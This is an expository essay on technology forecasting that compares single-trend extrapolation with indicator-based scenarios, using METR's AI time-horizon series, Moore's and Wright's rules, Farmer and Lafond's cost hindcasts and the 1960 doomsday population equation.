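# Forecasting technology from one trend or from several scenarios with indicators

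## What is being compared

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a machine, material or technique will appear, how well it will perform and how quickly people will adopt it. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the field became a structured discipline after the Second World War because the United States government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. One method is to fit a rule of growth to past measurements and extend it into the future. Another is to describe several possible futures and specify in advance the observations that would show which one is arriving.

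The two approaches can be compared by using each to forecast when an AI system will complete a software task that takes a skilled person a month.

### One question, answered twice

The data come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The question is when the best model's 50% time horizon will reach 167 hours, or one working month.

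A trend model is a fitted rule of growth, such as a constant doubling time, that a forecaster extends into the future. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and found a doubling every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. If a model has horizon h₀ on date t₀, and the doubling time is d, then a horizon of H arrives on the date

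t = t₀ + d × log₂(H / h₀).

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A horizon of 167 hours is 91 times as long, or about 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, reaching it would take 3.7 years, until the end of 2028. The central estimate of Kwa and colleagues is later, mid-2029, because they extended their fitted line and o3 was above it.

Newer data give earlier dates. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) refits METR's series with models released up to April 2026. In its fit to models since 2023, task length doubles every 129 days and reaches a work-month around September 2027. In its fit to all models since 2019, task length reaches a work-month in November 2028.

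A scenario describes a possible path into the future, with or without a probability. A set of scenarios is meant to span the outcomes that matter. For the month-long task, a small set might have three scenarios. In the fast scenario, the pace since 2023 holds and the task comes within reach in 2027. In the slow scenario, growth drops back to its long-run pace and the date is late 2028. In the stall, the task stays out of reach for a decade or longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction and checking, lists what could cause a stall: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation.

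The set of scenarios comes with indicators instead of a single date. An indicator is an observation, named in advance, that is more likely under one scenario than under another. By Malo and colleagues' numbers, the best model passes a 40-hour work-week around December 2026 in the fast scenario and around November 2027 in the slow one, so a model that passes 40 hours by the spring of 2027 would be evidence for the fast scenario. The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* classes monitoring as a way to gather data for forecasts, not as a forecast in itself. An observation helps to choose between scenarios only if they differ on how likely it is.

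A measurement to compare with these forecasts may already exist. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's newest evaluations in November 2026 and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article drawing on The Information's coverage, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work-week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. If that is right, a model released in September 2026 was about three months ahead of even the fast scenario, and the formula above now puts the month-long task in the spring of 2027. The comparison is loose because the figure is second-hand and METR had added much longer tasks to its suite, so the new measurement and the old trend are based on somewhat different sets of tasks.

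### One path or many, with or without probabilities

Choosing between a trend and scenarios is separate from choosing between one answer and probabilities, though people often treat the two choices as the same. A forecaster can combine them in four ways.

| | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **One path** | Bare trend line: doubling every 207 days, month-long tasks in mid-2029 | Trend with error bars: 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 |
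| **Several paths** | Scenarios: fast, slow, stall | Weighted scenarios: fast 50%, slow 30%, stall 20% |

A trend line alone gives a date but doesn't show how far off it could be. To estimate that uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times, for instance by resampling tasks, runs or models, and recorded when the trend in each altered dataset crossed 167 hours. Their 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (the paper's introduction gives a range that ends in mid-2031). This is a distributional forecast, which gives a probability for every possible outcome instead of a single value.

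The forecast still follows one path, since each of those altered datasets grows exponentially. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and the interval leaves both out. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the results, reports that a fit to the 2024 and 2025 models alone brings the date forward by about 2.5 years, which is more than the interval's full width of about two years. Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in this fit because it rests on seven models, but the size of the shift suggests that the choice of data matters at least as much as the noise.

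Malo and colleagues' paper contains both a trend and scenarios without probabilities. Its main subject is whether companies will build software instead of buying it, and it describes four routes. A buyer may hand the task to a general AI subscription, build a private tool, adopt a public alternative, or stay with the vendor for reliability and support. Each route has a measurable indicator, such as cancellations or renewals. Malo and colleagues state that the routes are not estimated probabilities and that they can coexist. The routes would therefore have to be redefined as mutually exclusive before anyone could assign them probabilities that add up to 100%.

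Weights turn a set of scenarios into a distributional forecast. If scenario k has weight wₖ and gives a probability Fₖ(t) of arrival by date t, the set as a whole gives

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t).

Statisticians call such an average a mixture. As an invented example, suppose the fast, slow and stall scenarios give chances of 95%, 50% and 5% for a month-long task by the end of 2028. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the mixture gives 63.5%. Moving 20 points of weight from the fast scenario to the stall scenario lowers it to 45.5%. The forecast can therefore depend heavily on the weights, which usually come from judgement.

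Treating the two choices as one leads to mistakes. A reader may assume the band around a trend covers the full range of futures, when it covers only the noise around one rule. A reader may also mistake three scenarios without probabilities for a forecast, and then give each a one-third probability or settle on the middle one, though the set gives no reason to do either. A detailed forecast can still follow a single path, as the narrative forecast AI 2027 does for most of its length.

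### Mean, median and mode

A forecast of an arrival date usually has a right-skewed distribution, because the event can't happen in the past but could come decades late. Three common summaries of the forecast therefore give different dates. The mode is the most likely date, the median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, and the mean is the average of all dates weighted by probability.

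Take an invented forecast in which the waiting time from the start of 2027 has a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows the bell curve), with a median of 3 years and a standard deviation σ of 0.8 on the log scale. Then

- mode = 3 × e^(−σ²) ≈ 1.6 years, or August 2028
- median = 3 years, or the start of 2030
- mean = 3 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 4.1 years, or early 2031.

The most likely calendar year is 2028, with a 22% chance. The chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is 31%, because 2027 adds less than 9% and the rest of the probability lies in the long tail after 2028. For any lognormal distribution, the chance of arrival by the mode is below 50%. It equals Φ(−σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

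So one forecaster who says "most likely 2028" and another who says "2030, as a median" may hold exactly the same view. The first forecaster would then have given a 69% chance that the event doesn't happen by the end of 2028. Another weakness of the mean is that it is infinite if the forecast leaves any chance that the event never happens, while the median is finite as long as that chance is below one half.

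### Where the two methods come from

Forecasting technology from a trend goes back at least to 1936, when Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published a study of aircraft costs. He found that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour cost of an aircraft by about 20%. In symbols, C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b), where x is cumulative output and b is about 0.32. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year, and he extended the trend ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975. Wright's rule depends on cumulative production and Moore's on time, so their forecasts diverge when production speeds up or slows down. The National Research Council uses Moore's law as its example of trend extrapolation and notes that extending a trend becomes harder to justify if the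 forces behind it change substantially.

Scenarios as a formal method began at RAND early in the Cold War. Herman Kahn used them there to think through nuclear deterrence, and published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. He often started from a "surprise-free" scenario and developed alternatives from it, knowing that a future without surprises was unlikely. Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s, before the embargo of October 1973, his team presented Shell's managers with several scenarios for the oil market, including one in which prices rose sharply. Wack cared more about changing the assumptions managers used to interpret the news than about predicting the right future.

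### What a time horizon measures

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the definition in its general form. Let p(t) be the probability that a model solves a task that takes a person time t. This falls as t grows, and the 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.5. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

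where h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful human attempts. For 29% of the tasks in the newer suite no valid measurement exists, and an expert's estimate stands in.

METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines the horizon as the task duration at which a model "is predicted to succeed" at a given rate. It does not measure how long a model runs on its own. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and Malo and colleagues' date for reaching a work-month horizon moves to between September 2028 and August 2030 at 80%. Each horizon is estimated from a curve, and there has been little data from long tasks to fit it. Of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) described in January,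 31 took eight hours or longer, and only 5 of those had measured human times. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for AI, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty for AI from the data, and found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes it harder to treat a doubling as a fixed unit of progress, but it doesn't overturn the exponential growth, which they do not dispute.

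METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work in that they are self-contained and a program can score them. When Kwa and colleagues tried models on METR's own internal coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. How much work a "month-long task" involves therefore depends on how well the person being timed knows the code. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that usage data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than the benchmark implies.

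Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is even more loosely defined. It means AI at or above human level across most cognitive work, but forecasters fill in the details differently, which greatly changes the dates they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference between the targets, since full automation also requires firms to adopt the technology. A model with a one-month horizon on software tasks would satisfy neither definition, and Kwa and colleagues say they are not forecasting AGI.

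### Two ways to be better

A forecasting method can be judged by its accuracy or by its usefulness in planning. Accuracy depends on whether events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, and on how narrow a range the forecaster can give without being wrong too often. The National Research Council prefers to judge by usefulness, and calls a forecast successful if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it.

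A forecast's accuracy and its usefulness for planning are separate. Sarma and colleagues point out that even if an official knows the correct chance of some event is 20%, the official still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Defence planners prepare for attacks they consider unlikely, and the preparation can be worth having even if the attack never comes. For AI, Sarma and colleagues propose triggers under which planners should revisit any assumption that depends on slow progress once systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. A planner can adopt that rule today without predicting when systems will reach that point.

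The planning standard is much harder to apply because nobody can observe the decisions the same organisation would have made without the forecast. This makes it difficult to check a claim that scenarios helped. Accuracy can be scored only where someone has stated probabilities, so scenarios without probabilities cannot be scored.

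## Forecasting from one growth model

Most of the evidence on how accurately trend models forecast comes from the costs of manufactured goods. Transistors, solar modules and industrial chemicals have yearly cost records that often run for a decade or more. A researcher can fit a growth rule to the early years of a record and compare its forecasts with the later costs. METR's record of time horizons starts only in 2019, so it provides much less data for this kind of test.

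### Moore's and Wright's rules

In the general form of Moore's rule, the cost of a technology changes by the same percentage every year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(t) is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit in year t, and the drift μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of that cost. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year. Wright's rule for aircraft can be written for any technology as p = B × x^(−w), where x is cumulative production (a stand-in for experience) and B and w are constants.

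The two rules have different policy implications. If Moore's rule is right, costs fall over time whatever anyone does, but if Wright's rule is right and experience causes the savings, a government can lower costs sooner by paying for more production. The rules still give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows at a steady rate. If log x rises by g each year, the log cost falls by w × g each year under Wright's rule, which is Moore's rule with a drift of −wg. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) credits this observation to a 1979 paper by Sahal, and it explains much of what the later tests found.

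### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Real costs scatter around any smooth curve, and a forecast depends on what the forecaster assumes about the scatter. Let y(t) be the logarithm of the cost. A regression on time fits a straight line with a fresh disturbance e(t) each year:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

A random walk with drift starts from last year's cost instead, and adds the drift and a shock n(t):

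y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Suppose a silicon shortage raises the price of solar modules 30% above the trend one year. A forecaster using the regression expects the price to return to the trend line the next year, because in that model one year's disturbance has no effect on the next. A forecaster using the random walk with a drift of −0.10 expects next year's price to be about 10% below this year's, and every later forecast is 30% higher than it would have been without the shortage.

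Nagy and colleagues used regressions because earlier writers had stated the rules that way. This produced an odd forecast for the cost of solar electricity, from data ending in 2009. More expensive materials had pushed costs above the fitted line in the last few years of data, so the forecast drops sharply in its first year to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the random walk instead and report that it forecasts more accurately on average, especially over short periods. Most of their series are too short for the standard statistical tests of which process produced them, so the main evidence for the random walk is its forecasting record.

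### How fast the error grows

The random walk has the further advantage that a forecaster can work out in advance how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Suppose the yearly shocks are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation K, which is the technology's yearly volatility. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. Call this estimate μ̂. The forecast for τ years ahead is then

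ŷ(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ

while the actual outcome is

y(t+τ) = y(t) + μτ + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ).

Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

The future shocks are τ independent terms, each with variance K², so together they have variance τK². The estimate μ̂ is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying the mistake in the drift by τ years multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past shocks caused the mistake in the drift and future shocks cause the rest, and since the two are independent their variances add:

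variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift, because nobody can foresee the shocks. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift from a limited record, and it shrinks with more data. The two are equal when τ = m. With five yearly changes of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, future shocks contribute 20 units of variance and the uncertain drift contributes 80.

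The forecaster also has to estimate K, and a short record can make a volatile technology look stable. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. Relative to the estimated K², the expected squared error is (m−1)/(m−3) times what it would be if K were known, where m is the number of yearly changes in the record. This factor is 2 for five yearly changes and 1.07 for 33.

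Solar modules illustrate the calculation, using rounded figures of −0.10 for drift, 0.15 for K and 33 past changes. For a forecast 17 years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.76 in log price. The central forecast is e^(−1.7), or about 18% of the starting price. A 95% range, 1.96 standard deviations either way, runs from about 4% to 81%. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, so the forecast for 2030 would be 15 cents, with a range from 3 to 67 cents.

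Most of this width comes from the assumption that shocks last. If the same 0.15 were the scatter around a fixed line, a regression on the 34 yearly prices would give a standard deviation of only about 0.18 and a 95% range from 13% to 26%. Two forecasters who agree on the data and the central price could therefore still differ this much about the risk.

The range widens again if shocks come in runs. Farmer and Lafond found that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, and they changed the model to

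y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

so that a fraction θ of each year's shock v carries over into the next year's change. A shock of size 1 then moves the cost permanently by 1 + θ. Part of this pattern may come from the way statisticians record the data, since averaging prices over a year creates some correlation between neighbouring changes. For long forecasts from long records, the variance grows by a factor of roughly (1+θ)²/(1+θ²).

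With Farmer and Lafond's preferred value of θ = 0.63, the full formula raises the standard deviation in the example from 0.76 to 1.03. The 95% range becomes about 2% to 138% of today's price, so it now includes a price increase. Farmer and Lafond estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the correlation between years, the same inputs give about 1%.

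The same method gives the odds that one technology will undercut another. Farmer and Lafond compared solar with an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and had no price trend. In the central forecasts, solar becomes cheaper than the rival in about 2024. But if the rival's price is as volatile as solar's, the formula gives only about a two-in-three chance that solar is cheaper in 2030.

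### How the formula did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested this approach with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past data made using only what was known at the time. They began with yearly costs for 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each of the remaining 53, they went through the record year by year, estimated the drift and volatility from the latest five changes, and forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

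Farmer and Lafond could pool these forecasts because they divided each error by the technology's own estimated volatility. In their data, volatility is 0.02 for milk costs and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, so an error of a given size is much more unusual for milk than for sequencing. Many of the forecasts overlap, and one unusual year can distort dozens of them. They also simulated datasets of the same shape and ran the whole procedure on them to see how far the results could depart from the theory by chance alone.

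The errors grew with the forecasting period about as τ + τ²/m implies. However, the version without correlation between years underestimated the squared errors by about half, and the simulations clearly ruled it out. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors agreed well with the actual ones from three to 20 years ahead but were slightly too low at one and two years. The spread of the errors also agreed with the predicted distribution. Farmer and Lafond had chosen 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so some agreement was guaranteed, but a single value had to fit all 20 forecasting periods and could easily have failed to do so.

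Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead were slightly too optimistic about how fast technologies would improve. Farmer and Lafond treat this result cautiously because few of their series are long enough to test such forecasts, but this is the range where long-term planners would most want to use the method.

### Whether production predicts better than time

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's rule the same way on 51 of these technologies, relating each year's change in log cost to that year's change in log cumulative production. Each forecast used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have, and this gave Wright's rule a large advantage. Even so, it did only slightly better than Moore's rule, and when one rule made a large error, the other usually made a similar one.

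Their error formula shows why. For Wright's rule the variance is

σ²(τ + S²/Q)

where σ is the yearly noise, S is the total growth in log cumulative production over the forecast period, and Q is the sum of the squared yearly growth rates in the past data. If experience grows by the same amount r every year, then S = τr and Q = mr², and the formula becomes σ²(τ + τ²/m), the same as for Moore's rule. Wright's rule can be much more accurate only if experience has grown unevenly, because then the data show how costs respond to it.

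Cumulative production usually grows steadily, since a sum over many years smooths out the good and bad ones. Lafond and colleagues calculate that when production grows by about 10% a year, the yearly growth of cumulative production has only about a twentieth of the variance of production growth. For solar modules, Wright's rule implies a drift of −0.1209 a year, close to the directly measured drift of −0.1213.

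Nagy and colleagues had earlier reached much the same result with regressions. They compared six rules on 62 technologies, each with a record of 10 to 39 years.

| Rule | What the cost depends on | Result in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time | Close to the best, somewhat worse at long range |
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the year before | Similar to Wright |
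| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted past data well, forecast badly |

The Nordhaus rule did so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final ranking. It combines Moore's and Wright's rules. Because time and cumulative production rise together, their effects are hard to separate in the data. The extra flexibility improved the fit to the past but made the forecasts worse, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

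Across 37,745 measured errors, the remaining five rules performed almost alike. Nagy and colleagues modelled the square root of the error in log cost, which started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 for each year ahead. A typical price forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between rules, so accuracy depended much more on the technology than on whether the forecaster used Moore's or Wright's rule.

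The two rules' forecasts for solar prices can differ widely if production growth changes. Cumulative solar production had been growing by about 37% a year, according to Lafond and colleagues. If that growth rate halved (on the log scale), module prices would fall to about 55% of today's level in ten years under Wright's rule, while the forecast under Moore's rule would still be 30%. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such changes to test which rule forecasts prices more accurately when they happen.

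Forecasting cost at a given date with Wright's rule also requires a production forecast, which may be the harder part. Wagenvoort (2026) notes in an Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for decarbonisation. If production forecasts are too low, Wright's rule makes future costs look too high. Lafond and colleagues also caution that nobody has established that production causes costs to fall. Lower prices raise demand, so falling costs may partly cause the growth in production.

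### The case for relying on one model

These results support a fairly strong argument for forecasting from a single trend model. The argument assumes that technology trends persist, that breaks in them are rare enough to tolerate, that a forecaster can measure the likely error beforehand, and that the method leaves little room for choices that favor a desired result. If all four assumptions hold, a forecaster can extend the past rate of change, add a realistic error band, and ignore most arguments that this time will be different. Farmer and Lafond claim somewhat less. They offer their method as a benchmark and want forecasters to use it alongside expert opinion.

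The hindcasts are good evidence that trends persist for a decade or two. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as expected if the underlying process were constant. If rates of progress had drifted a lot, forecasts from a short recent record would have beaten those from a long one. Solar module prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 despite a large departure from the trend in the early 2000s.

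The assumption of a constant growth rate is weaker over longer periods, and Moore's law is a counterexample. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes how the doubling time for components on a chip went from one year to 18 months and then to two years. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Trends can also speed up. Nagy and colleagues cite work that found information technology improving faster than exponentially over long periods, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only within about 50 years.

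A structural break is a lasting change in the rate or form of a trend, and several of Farmer and Lafond's series contain one. They did not try to predict or model breaks, but the breaks made some of their hindcasts fail. The measured errors include those failures, so a band that matches the errors already allows for breaks at their usual frequency. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the argument, because it means the possibility of a break is not by itself a reason to reject the forecast.

 

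But the allowance is an average and may not suit the technology in question. When Farmer and Lafond estimated the correlation between years separately for each technology, they got an average of about 0.25, but they needed a value of 0.63 to account for the forecast errors. They point out that estimates from such short series are poor. The higher value may also make up for occasional changes in the drift, which the model leaves out. In that case the band would be too wide for technologies with a steady drift and too narrow for those whose drift is about to change.

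The hindcast results also depend on the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. They chose which to exclude using the complete records, so someone forecasting nuclear costs early on could not have known to exclude nuclear power. The hindcasts therefore show how well the method works for technologies that kept improving, but provide less evidence about the risk that a promising one stops. The cost of building coal plants, for example, fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any mathematical description of a technology's costs is likely to fail when the technology itself changes substantially.

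Measuring a forecast's error beforehand requires pooling thousands of forecasts across many technologies, because a single series of 15 or 20 years is too short to show whether a 95% band contains the outcome 95% of the time. Pooling works only if all the technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ just in drift and volatility. Farmer and Lafond call this a bold assumption, and their results are consistent with it.

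The evidence is narrower than the number of forecasts suggests. All three studies draw mainly on one collection, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, so they do not independently confirm one another. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical and metal records come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, because the database collects experience curves from the literature instead of sampling technologies at random.

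The random walk leaves the forecaster less room for wishful choices than most methods do. Given a cost series, the drift depends only on the first and last values, and the volatility depends on the yearly changes. Expert forecasts are not constrained in this way, and Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for decades.

A forecaster still has to decide what to measure, when the record starts and which curve to fit before doing the arithmetic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of trend extrapolation, reports that no method is generally accepted as the best and that success depends on picking a suitable curve. The starting date has a modest effect for solar. Farmer and Lafond's record gives a drift of −0.10, and the longer record in Lafond and colleagues gives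 −0.12, which lowers the central forecast in the earlier example from 18% of today's price to 13%, a change well inside the error band. The choice of data matters much more for METR's time horizons, as the fit to the 2024 and 2025 models alone showed.

### From unit costs to capabilities

Even if all four premises hold for unit costs, many questions about technology are not about unit costs. A unit cost is the price of more of the same thing, such as a watt of solar capacity. Forecasters can use it to predict when a product will become cheap enough to compete, but not to predict directly when a machine will do something no machine has done before. For instance, they can use the falling price of computing to estimate how much computing a fixed budget will buy in 2030. To predict what an AI system will be able to do, they also need a rule that relates computing to capability, and that rule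 has errors of its own.

The unit itself can also change. Nagy and colleagues note that no single number captures a technology's performance, and that a transistor in a modern chip is quite different from the separate component people bought decades ago. Farmer and Lafond face the same problem with television sets, which improved greatly in quality while their price fell. They expect that better units would make their forecasts more accurate, but adjusting every series was too much work, and dropping the doubtful ones would have left little data.

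A forecaster could apply Farmer and Lafond's formula to AI capabilities by replacing the log cost with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, then calculating a drift, a volatility and an error band. With about seven yearly changes in the data, a forecast seven years ahead would have as much uncertainty from the estimated drift as from future shocks, and the poorly known volatility would raise the expected squared error by another half. The larger difficulty is that such bands were tested in hindcasts of unit costs, and a capability trend might break more often or follow a different process. The forecaster would need separate hindcasts on capability measures to know whether the error band is the right width. Nguyen and Fithian's evidence against treating a doubling as a fixed unit of progress is a further problem.

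## When the same data fit several curves

An error bar calculated from one growth model shows how far off the forecast could be if that model is right. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula and Kwa and colleagues' interval both have this limit, so neither covers model uncertainty, which is doubt about which growth model is right. More data won't fix this by itself, because a longer record can also narrow the error bar around a wrong model.

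### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Three common growth rules differ in what happens to the relative growth rate (growth as a share of the current level) as the level h rises. In exponential growth it stays at a constant rate r:

dh/dt = r × h, so h(t) = h₀ × e^(rt)

The quantity then doubles every ln 2 / r years. In logistic growth the rate falls as the quantity nears a ceiling L:

dh/dt = r × h × (1 − h/L), so h(t) = L / (1 + (L/h₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

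This curve is S-shaped, and its steepest point, the inflection, comes at half the ceiling. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the level:

dh/dt = a × h^(1 + 1/k), so h(t) = C / (T − t)^k

Here a, C and k are constants. The relative growth rate is k/(T − t), and h becomes infinite at time T. Forecasters use the looser term "superexponential" for any growth in which each doubling is quicker than the last. Some such curves never reach infinity, so the term alone doesn't specify a forecast.

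An invented example shows how slowly exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves separate. All three start at 1 and initially grow at a rate that would double them every year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbola becomes infinite in year 20.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16 | 22 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 1,190 |
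| 12 | 804 | 4,096 | about 330,000 |
| 20 | 999 | about 1 million | infinite |

After four years the highest value is only 40% above the lowest. METR's horizon estimates often have intervals that reach a factor of two in either direction, so four years of such data could not distinguish these curves. Fitting each curve to the data would also adjust its starting level and speed, which would bring the curves even closer together.

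The logistic curve's ceiling L and the hyperbola's date T matter most for the long-range forecast, but they hardly affect the early data. At 1% of its ceiling, a logistic curve grows only 1% more slowly than the matching exponential. The hyperbola's growth rate also changes little while T is far away.

### An infinite population in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a hyperbolic equation for world population. They fitted it to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958:

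N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The population becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, and doubles each time the years remaining until then fall by about half. They reasoned that a larger population can grow faster because people can communicate and so cooperate against nature. The curve matched the population estimates to within about 7% on average, and they gave the date an error of 5.5 years either way. They argued for cutting families to just over two children, but thought any means of controlling the population would be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

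The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates, in billions. The exponential starts at the equation's 1960 level and keeps growing at the equation's 1960 rate, 1.5% a year.

| Year | Hyperbolic equation | Exponential from 1960 | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Twenty years after publication, the two curves were still only about 6% apart, and the actual population was above both. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the hyperbola in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. In 2000 the hyperbola was about 12% too high and the exponential 18% too low, so anyone comparing them that year would have preferred the hyperbola. By 2020 the hyperbola gave more than three times the actual population.

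The equation's failure was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in the total population. The equation implies growth of 3% a year in 1994, but UN estimates put actual growth at about 1.5%, down from a peak of a little over 2% in the 1960s. Alexander's essay *1960* (2019) attributes the failure to that slowdown, which broke the link between a larger population and faster growth. The stated error of 5.5 years assumed hyperbolic growth and covered only uncertainty about when the population would become infinite.

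### Three doubling times from METR's series

Forecasters can face much the same problem even when they assume exponential growth, as the METR series shows. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update with more tasks, estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A work-month of 167 hours is 31 times as long, or 4.97 doublings. The forecast date for a work-month horizon then depends on which models the forecaster uses to estimate the doubling time.

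| Models in the fit | Doubling time | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |

METR's confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. Those limits put the date between May 2027 and February 2028, a range that contains neither of the other two dates in the table. The starting point is also uncertain, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, that uncertainty can move the date up to five months earlier or four months later.

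The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. On METR's previous task suite, the fit since 2023 gave a doubling time of 165 days, which would put the month-long horizon in February 2028 from the same starting point. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the line through them became steeper. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

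In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it estimated horizons. Its software had penalised steep curves when fitting success rates against task length, so every fitted curve came out slightly too shallow. This overstated the strongest models' 50% horizons, the task length at which they succeed half the time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% would delay the three dates by about four, six and nine weeks. The doubling times would also lengthen a little, because the correction lowers recent horizons most. The choice of period still matters far more, since the first and last dates in the table are 17 months apart.

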